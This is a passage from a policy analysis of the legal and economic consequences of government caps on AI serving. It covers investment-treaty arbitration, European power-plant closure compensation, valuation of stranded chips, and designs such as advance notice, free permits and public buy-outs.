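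The comparison has limits. The tribunal deferred to Uruguay largely because scientists agree that smoking kills, and they agree much less about whether serving more AI would cause a catastrophe. A ban on a model that had helped someone build a weapon would be easier to defend than a cap on all serving, since most serving goes to ordinary office work and programming. One of the three arbitrators also dissented on the one-version rule, finding it arbitrary.

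### If the limit itself comes from a treaty

An AI treaty would not usually cancel a government's duties under older investment treaties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if the same countries have joined two treaties and cannot obey both, the later one generally prevails. But a government can usually obey both by enforcing the limit and paying investors whose rights this breaches. The treaties would conflict only if the AI treaty forbade or excluded compensation.

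Egypt approved a resort near the pyramids in the 1970s, canceled it in 1978 after public protests, and later defended the cancellation by citing the UN convention that protects world heritage. In *SPP v. Egypt* (1992), the tribunal accepted that Egypt could protect the site but still ordered it to pay $27.7 million. The convention did reduce the award. Egypt had registered the site in 1979, and the tribunal refused to count profits from building there after that date because the work would have been illegal. Under an AI treaty, an owner could likewise still claim compensation, but the amount could exclude profits from unlawful serving.

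An AI treaty would also help a government show that its limit was reasonable. In Philip Morris's case against Uruguay, the tribunal gave weight to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, even though the company had brought its claim under a treaty with Switzerland, which had not ratified the convention. Investors from countries outside the AI treaty would keep their rights but face a stronger defense. If the UN Security Council imposed the limit, the UN Charter would give that obligation priority over investment treaties.

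Many investment treaties contain exceptions for national security. The exception in the US trade agreement with South Korea is the strongest. If either government invokes it, the tribunal must find that it applies, so the US government could probably end any Korean claim over a serving limit simply by invoking it. The US agreement with Singapore also lets each government judge what its security requires, but it doesn't require the tribunal to find that the exception applies. A tribunal therefore has more room to ask whether the government acted in good faith.

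Tribunals that can review a security defense may accept only part of it. India canceled a lease of satellite frequencies in 2011, partly because its armed forces wanted them. A tribunal decided in 2016 that security justified taking back 60 percent of the frequencies, and that India had expropriated the other 40 percent. If a government capped serving partly for safety and partly to save electricity, a tribunal could similarly accept only part of its security defense.

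No tribunal has yet ruled on a limit placed on AI for security reasons. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* calls it an open question how US chip export controls would interact with investors' treaty rights. The most similar pending case may be Huawei's claim against Sweden, which excluded the company's equipment from its 5G networks on security grounds. Huawei seeks 5.2 billion kronor, or about $569 million, according to UNCTAD.

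Governments that negotiate a limit could agree to bar claims over it. The successor to the Trans-Pacific Partnership lets its members refuse arbitration over tobacco rules, and an AI treaty could include a similar clause for serving limits. The clause would bind only investors from countries that signed. Ending an investment treaty would block claims more slowly, because most treaties protect existing investments for 10 or 20 years after termination. EU members agreed in 2020 to cancel this extended protection among themselves, though lawyers dispute whether states can do this to investors who relied on it.

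### What European governments paid to close power plants

Owners outside the United States can also sue in local courts, and European governments have paid billions to close power plants early. The largest payments went to owners who held specific rights or got little notice.

A 2002 German law gave each nuclear reactor a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce, and companies could transfer unused amounts to other reactors. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, parliament added closing dates, which made some of these allowances unusable. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that Germany could end nuclear power without compensating owners for everything they lost, but that it had to make up for the unusable allowances and for some investments companies had made after a short-lived extension of reactor lives in 2010.

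| Company | Payment agreed in March 2021 |
|---|---|
| Vattenfall | €1,425m |
| RWE | €880m |
| EnBW | €80m |
| E.ON | €42.5m |
| Total | about €2.43bn |

Vattenfall, which belongs to the Swedish state, had also claimed €4.3 billion under the Energy Charter Treaty. Quinn Emanuel cites the settlement as proof that the threat of arbitration can produce compensation. The threat may have helped, but the constitutional ruling was probably the main reason Germany paid. RWE, a German company that could not use the treaty against Germany, received the same €33.22 per megawatt-hour for its lost allowances as Vattenfall did.

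Serving permits under a cap would resemble those allowances. A company that lost a ten-year tradable permit after three years would have a much stronger claim than one that had never held a permit when the first cap took effect.

Germany's exit from coal cost more. It agreed to pay up to €4.35 billion to close plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal, with €2.6 billion going to RWE and up to €1.75 billion to LEAG, a Czech-owned company. In return, both companies gave up the right to sue or go to arbitration. About €1.2 billion of LEAG's money is for restoring mines and supporting workers. LEAG gets the other €550 million only if later calculations show that its plants would have made money after their closing dates. This condition keeps Germany from paying for profits that the market would have wiped out anyway. A government limiting AI serving would face the same problem with forecasts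 of AI demand.

The Netherlands paid most of its coal plant owners nothing for a ban on burning coal for power that takes effect in 2030. RWE and Uniper had opened new plants there only a few years before parliament passed the ban in 2019. A court in The Hague rejected their claims in 2022 because the companies had about ten years to adapt, could burn other fuels such as wood, and should have expected stricter climate rules when they decided to build. The government did pay Vattenfall €52.5 million for its Hemweg plant in Amsterdam, which had to stop at the end of 2019 with almost no notice. The closest of these measures to a cut in AI serving was a limit that held coal plants to about a third of their full output for part of 2022, for which the government promised compensation.

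A Danish case concerns equipment that ages more like accelerators do. In 2023 Denmark ordered the network company TDC NET to remove Huawei equipment from part of its fibre network. A Copenhagen court ruled in June 2026 that this was an expropriation under the Danish constitution and awarded the company 80 million kroner (about $12 million) of the 195 million it had sought. Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*, reports that the judges stressed that TDC NET had built the network in good faith since 2011 and that the order was aimed at that company alone. An order to shut one campus would also single out one company, but a national serving cap would not.

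### How a tribunal would value the chips

Compensation for an expropriation is usually what a buyer would have paid for the investment just before the government acted. Many treaties require tribunals to ignore any earlier fall in price caused by news of the coming expropriation. That would matter for AI companies, whose shares might drop for months while a bill moved through a legislature.

Tribunals are reluctant to base that value on forecasts for projects that have not started operating. Bear Creek claimed $522 million based on the profits it expected and received $18.2 million, roughly what it had spent. Brattle's *Damages from expropriation of silver mining project*, by consultants who worked for Peru, points out that the claim did not fit the low value investors had put on the company's shares before the revocation. In *Windstream*, the tribunal looked at sales of similar European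 projects, which suggested a value of €18–24 million. It took the midpoint, converted it to C$31.2 million and subtracted a C$6 million deposit the company still had.

The half-built campus from the earlier example shows how much the method matters. Its owner has spent $1.3 billion, close to the $1.4 billion that the right to finish it was worth. But an owner who forecast that the finished site would be worth $12 billion instead of $8.3 billion would claim $5.1 billion. Based on these two awards, a tribunal would probably allow about $1.3 billion, minus what the land and grid connection could still be sold for.

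An operating campus has real income to project, and the short life of its equipment makes valuation easier. Valuing the two-year-old campus requires a forecast of only three more years of chip income, some of it already fixed by contracts, whereas valuing a mine may require a forecast of 30 years. Under a cut with a government auction, the loss is $3.5 billion when calculated from the campus's expected earnings and $3.0 billion when calculated from its book value of $5.7 billion.

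Each claimant would recover only its own share of the loss. If lenders were owed $4 billion on that campus, the cut would reduce the owners' stake from $2.2 billion to nothing and cost the lenders $1.3 billion. A Singaporean fund with 40 percent of the shares could claim at most $0.9 billion. The lenders would need treaty protection of their own. If a developer still had to pay for the chips under a take-or-pay contract, the developer would bear most of the loss.

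The chips would probably be worthless before anyone was paid. Windstream waited more than three and a half years for its first award, and Vattenfall waited almost nine for its settlement. Restoring the right to serve would be of little use by then, so interest would be an important part of the award. At 5 percent a year, a loss of $3.5 billion grows to about $4.3 billion in four years. A neocloud with debts due every month might fail long before an award, and its creditors would then pursue the claim.

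An investor that wins an award may still have trouble collecting it. A study of awards made through 2021 at the World Bank's arbitration center found that governments paid or settled in about 90 percent of the cases with a known outcome. But Spain still had at least $1.3 billion unpaid by late 2025, and its creditors have pursued it in foreign courts. In one case, a US judge entered judgment against Spain for more than €106 million in a dispute started by the Japanese company Eurus, according to Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute*. The judgment went to Blasket, which had taken over the claim.

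## Could a limit be phased in or paid for so that less capital is stranded?

A government could avoid much of the loss from a serving limit by giving owners time to wear out the chips they already have. Two years' notice of a cut would reduce the loss on the two-year-old campus from $3.5 billion to $1.5 billion. But companies would keep serving in the meantime, and might serve much more than before. A government that considered today's serving dangerous would do better to start the limit at once and pay the owners.

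| Design | Whose loss it reduces | What it costs the public | How far it weakens the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Chip owners, and developers who rent chips | No money, but the danger continues | Postpones it, and serving may grow first |
| Exemption of existing sites | Existing owners and their lenders | Higher prices for AI users | Turns a cut into a freeze at best |
| Free serving permits | Whoever gets the permits | Lost auction income | Not at all, if the total stays the same |
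| Public buy-out | Owners and lenders who sell | The purchase price | Not at all, if the chips stay off |
| Conversion to permitted uses | Owners of idle chips | Subsidies and inspections | Slightly or badly, depending on the definition |

### Advance notice

The legislature could give advance notice by passing the limit now and starting it later. The table below shows the present value, on the day the law passes, of the capital that a cut with a government auction would strand. The calculation again uses a five-year chip life.

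| Notice | Campus that opens the day the law passes | Campus already two years old |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.7bn | $3.5bn |
| Two years | $2.8bn | $1.5bn |
| Four years | $1.2bn | $0.6bn |

With four years' notice, the older campus's chips wear out before the cut begins, and the remaining loss is in the building and power works. Notice would also help developers, whose take-or-pay contracts usually last two to six years, but it would do much less for a company with a 20-year data-center lease.

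A long notice period can provoke a rush to build. Suppose an owner could fill an empty hall with $5.6 billion of new equipment. With four years' notice, the equipment would run at full load for four years and at half load for the fifth. Its earnings would be worth $6.6 billion, so the owner would still buy it. With two years' notice, its earnings would be worth only $5.0 billion, and the owner would leave the hall empty. The owner would break even with a little under three years' notice.

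The rush would be worse if companies got better treatment for building early. In *Transition Policy*, a study of how governments should treat investments made under old rules, Kaplow (2003) warns that companies may speed up projects to qualify for those rules. If a company's permits depended on how much it served on the day the limit began, even short notice would give it a reason to build. Legislators could prevent this by using a date before the bill became public instead.

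Growth during the notice period could also make the limit more destructive when it took effect. At the recent pace of 3.4-fold a year, capacity would grow nearly 12-fold in two years. A freeze at the level from the start of the notice period would then idle more than 90 percent of it.

Cutting in steps avoids much of this problem. If the law lowered permitted serving by 10 percent of today's level each year for five years, companies could serve as much in total over that period as they would with two years at today's level followed by three at half. The loss on the two-year-old campus would also be similar, at about $1.7 billion, but serving would start to fall immediately. Kaplow, too, generally prefers a partial reform that starts at once to a full one that starts late, because the last part of a reform usually achieves the least. This reasoning suits a danger that grows with the amount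 of AI in use, but not a danger from one particular model that might do serious harm on a small number of chips.

Scher and colleagues designed the staged plan in MIRI's draft treaty to build trust between governments, not to protect investors. The plan begins with joint declarations and shared information between the United States and China. Negotiators take up binding limits in the third of six stages, and the treaty takes effect in the fourth. This would give investors some warning, but the plan sets no dates for the stages.

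The MIRI draft treaty sets short deadlines once it is in force. Inspectors start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. An appendix allows two years for the smallest covered clusters, although the treaty article gives governments only 120 days to consolidate all covered clusters. Starting with the largest clusters strands little under this draft, because monitored sites may keep serving. A serving cut in the same order would strand more, since it would start with the largest sites, many of which are the newest.

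### Exempting existing sites

A cut that exempted every existing site would be a freeze at best, because there would be nothing left to cut. Capacity could still grow if owners were allowed to replace old chips with faster ones. Exempting chips instead of sites would prevent this, because each exemption would end when its chip was retired. Owners bought most of today's AI equipment in 2025 and 2026, so nearly all of it would still be running at the end of 2029 and nearly all would be gone by the end of 2031. Exempting installed chips from a cut would therefore be much like giving four or five years' notice, except that newly bought chips would not benefit.

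The MIRI draft could produce a similar result. It would let the council that runs the treaty limit yearly chip production to replacements for ageing chips and a modest expansion. If the council allowed fewer replacements than retirements, capacity would shrink without anyone switching off a working chip.

An exemption can leave owners richer than they were before the law because, as Kaplow notes, a ban that applies only to newcomers protects incumbents from competition. A freeze that doubled chip rents would add $6.0 billion to the campus's value, and AI users would pay for that gain. Owners would also have a reason to run exempt equipment for too long. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set its strictest standards for new power plants, and many old coal plants ran for decades afterward.

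Shavell (2008) makes an economic case for sometimes exempting companies from a new rule if they complied with an older one. Adjusting to the new rule is costly, and the only benefit is the improvement over the older rule. For example, a regulator might reasonably exempt a site with good monitoring equipment from buying a slightly better version. The argument is much weaker for exemptions from the first serving cap, because no site has complied with an earlier one.

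### Free serving permits

A government could give existing owners some of the permits under a cap and auction the rest. The cap on total serving would be just as strict, but the public would lose the auction income from the permits given away.

Research on carbon trading suggests that giving away a small share of permits can be enough to protect companies' profits. Hafstead, Goulder and Dworsky (2010), in *Impacts of Alternative Emissions Allowance Allocation Methods Under a Federal Cap-and-Trade Program*, modeled a US cap on greenhouse gases. They found that giving away less than 15 percent of the permits would generally prevent profit losses in the eight industries that would otherwise lose the largest share of their profits. Companies pass most of the permits' cost on to customers, so their profits fall by much less than the permits are worth.

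Giving away more permits can produce windfall profits. European power companies received most of their carbon permits free after 2005, but raised electricity prices anyway and kept the extra revenue. From 2013 the EU made most of them buy their permits.

For AI serving, the share of permits that a campus would need to receive free to recover its loss from a cut depends mainly on how customers respond to higher prices and how long the permits last. The table shows this share for the two-year-old campus, which loses $3.5 billion, assuming that the extra profit from scarcity stays constant and the campus can collect all of it on each free permit.

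| Price elasticity of demand | Price of serving after the cut | Free share needed, three-year permits | Free share needed, ten-year permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 38% | 16% |
| 1 | 2 times | More than 100% | 49% |
| 2 | 1.4 times | More than 100% | More than 100% |

The 15 percent result therefore applies here only if customers keep buying at much higher prices and the permits last longer than the chips. The best data on AI prices suggest an elasticity near 1, at which owners would need to receive about half of their permits free for ten years.

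One reason for the difference is that a power company can cut its emissions by burning gas instead of coal and still sell nearly as much electricity. Under a cap on tokens, a data center can comply only by serving fewer tokens. A cap on operations would be more like a limit on carbon emissions, because better software could still produce more tokens with the same number of operations.

The permits must also go to whichever company bears the loss. This is usually the campus owner, but it is the AI developer if a take-or-pay contract still requires it to pay rent.

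*Emissions trading with profit-neutral permit allocations* (Hepburn, Quah and Ritz, 2013) derives a more general rule for industries with a few large competitors. The share of permits that must be free to keep total industry profits unchanged is lower than the industry's Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. Five equal companies have an index of 5 × 0.2², or 20 percent, so they would need less than a fifth of their permits free. But the rule assumes that each company can expand at a constant cost. A data center at full load can't expand until its owner installs more chips, so the rule is a poor guide to the first years of a serving cap.

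Under a freeze, working sites might not need free permits, because they would lose nothing at first even if the government auctioned every permit, provided chip rents held steady.

### A public buy-out

In a buy-out, the government pays owners to close or sell their sites. How much investors lose depends on the price. The owner of the two-year-old campus is fully compensated only if the government pays what the campus was worth before the law, $6.2 billion, rather than what it would sell for after a cut.

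Buying half of the world's existing serving capacity at pre-law prices and switching it off would cost roughly $375 billion, if serving accounts for 55 percent of the equipment. The other half could then run at full load. If the elasticity of demand were 1, auctioning permits to the remaining sites would raise about $125 billion a year, enough to cover the purchase in three years before interest. At an elasticity of 2, covering it would take more than seven years. AI users would ultimately pay, through higher prices. When the United States ended its tobacco quotas in 2004, it used a similar method, paying quota owners and growers about $10 billion over ten years with money raised from tobacco companies.

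A government could spend less by asking owners to bid for closure payments and accepting the lowest offers. In its first auction to close hard-coal plants, in 2020, Germany accepted bids for 4.8 gigawatts at a total cost of €317 million. Owners of the least profitable AI sites would probably bid lowest, so the government might pay for some sites that were about to close anyway.

The MIRI draft's article on chip consolidation contains no clause on paying owners. In their commentary on the article, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use eminent domain, which requires compensation. In their appendix, they add that governments might buy chips outright, subsidize electricity for owners who move chips to monitored sites, or buy broken chips at a reduced price so that governments can certify their destruction. The appendix sets no prices. The web version of the notes, on If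 Anyone Builds It, likewise allows large data centers to stay in private hands and does not discuss payment.

The most developed American plan for using stranded data centers assumes a market crash instead of a legal limit. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, March 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes that public bodies buy the data centers of bankrupt companies and turn them into a public cloud. Congress could authorize the national laboratories to buy them, perhaps in court-ordered auctions, and researchers could get access through the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that already has a pilot. Ramzanali opposes bailouts and warns public bidders not to push up prices.

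This plan would do little for investors under a serving limit, because it depends on buying after they have taken the loss. Lenders might recover slightly more with an extra bidder at the auction. The public cloud would also have to obey the cap. Exempting it would weaken the limit, and former owners could argue in court that the government had forced down the price of their property and then taken the benefit.

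### Conversion to permitted uses

Converting idle equipment to lawful uses reduces the loss. Legislators could exempt some uses from the cap, such as weather forecasting or drug discovery, and pay part of the cost of switching. The MIRI draft similarly encourages AI research for specific applications, including medicine and climate modeling. It would also let inspectors slow the connections between chips so that the chips could serve models but not train them. A serving cap with the same rule would prevent training, the largest alternative use for the chips.

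Government demand for computing could replace only part of the lost income. Suppose the government rented the idle half of the campus for research at $0.4 billion a year. Running those chips would cost the owner an extra $0.1 billion a year, so over three years the rental would reduce the loss from $3.5 billion to $2.7 billion. A year's rent for this one campus would be two thirds of the cost of building the El Capitan supercomputer. Ramzanali mentions a related proposal for companies to lease spare computing to government systems.

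The main danger to the limit is that an exemption for "scientific use" would give companies a reason to classify as much work as possible as science. A chemist may use the same general model as a copywriter, so the choice of model would not show which work is scientific. An exemption for named programs at inspected sites would be harder to abuse, but it would also keep fewer chips in use.

### Does a promise of payment cause overbuilding?

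Constitutions and treaties may require some payment, but economists have asked whether a government should promise more than the law demands. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) found that when the government's decision to take land does not depend on how owners use it, paying nothing is efficient and full compensation is not, because owners who know they will get their money back build too much on land the government may need. When owners' choices can affect the government's decision, neither rule is generally efficient.

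The same incentive could affect data centers. Suppose a campus costs $8.2 billion and would be worth $9.0 billion without a limit. Investors see a 40 percent chance of a cut two years after opening, which would reduce that value by $2.8 billion. The expected value is $7.9 billion, so they don't build. If the government promises full compensation, they get $9.0 billion either way and will build, even though the chips may soon stand idle.

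*An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow, 1986) extended this argument to changes in law generally. Kaplow treats a new law as a risk like any other, which markets usually handle better than the government does. The later paper compares it to flooding. If the state pays for flood damage, people build more houses on the flood plain, whereas private insurers can charge them for the extra risk. Large companies with many shareholders need less protection because each shareholder bears only a small part of the loss. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, credits Kaplow with overturning the conventional view.

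If the government does provide relief, Kaplow prefers cash to exemptions and exemptions to delay. Cash encourages overbuilding, as the other two do, but it lets the harmful activity stop immediately. Kaplow also thinks a government that compensates losers should consider taxing winners. After a serving limit, the winners would include owners whose permitted campuses had doubled in value.

Markets may be worse at spreading this risk than Kaplow's argument assumes. Unlike a flood, which damages one valley, a worldwide cut would reduce the value of AI shares, chip loans and data-center bonds on the same day, and an insurer that covered many owners would face all their claims at once. That weakens the case against any public relief, though it supports helping savers and small lenders much more than helping a company like Microsoft.

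Economists disagree about whether compensation affects investment. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, found that the compensation rule does not change how much landowners invest, but in that model the landowners themselves authorize how much land the government acquires. Data-center owners would have no such control over a serving limit.

*Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity* argues for full exemption when the government used a subsidy to encourage the investment. A government that breaks such promises may have to offer larger subsidies next time. This argument would help an owner who built because of a tax break and then lost it, but a tax break is not a promise of unlimited serving.

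The main argument for compensating owners is that a government may ignore costs that fall on other people. If the treasury pays nothing when AI serving is halved, legislators may choose a deeper cut than safety requires. Kaplow replies that the treasury doesn't receive most of the benefits either, so making it bear the full cost could leave the government too reluctant to impose limits. Legislators are also unlikely to overlook the owners' losses, because a few large losers can lobby effectively and the companies that own most AI data centers are among the richest in the world. Compensation might make a limit easier to pass by reducing these companies' opposition.

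It may also be unfair for a few investors to pay for everyone's safety. Kaplow considers it circular to argue that investors should be compensated because they expected to be, since people expect compensation only if governments usually pay it. That objection is weaker when a law closes one campus and doubles the value of its neighbor, because the owner of the closed site can object to the unequal treatment without having expected any payment.

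### Investors who built after limits were proposed

An investor who knew that a limit might come has a weaker case for compensation, because the price they paid may already have reflected the risk. If buyers saw a 20 percent chance of a cut that would reduce the $6.2 billion campus's value by $3.5 billion, they would have paid about $5.5 billion for it. If the cut came and the government paid the full $3.5 billion, they would have $6.2 billion in cash and property, $0.7 billion more than they paid.

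It is hard to decide which proposals count as a warning, because anyone can publish a draft treaty and most drafts never become law. A careful reader of the 2025 MIRI draft would have concluded that training was at risk but that data centers could go on serving existing models. The draft gave little warning of a cap on total serving. The July 2026 bill to let the US government shut down the most powerful models gave a much clearer warning of a model ban, but not of a freeze or a cut.

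The date of a formal proposal by a body with the power to adopt it would be a fairer cutoff, much like the date FERC used for utilities' stranded costs in the 1990s. When legislators introduce a bill to limit AI serving, they could announce that equipment ordered after that day will get no exemption, free permits or payment. That would discourage a rush to build during debate on the bill. The date would matter a great deal, because about two thirds of the money spent on AI infrastructure in 2025 and 2026 was spent in 2026.
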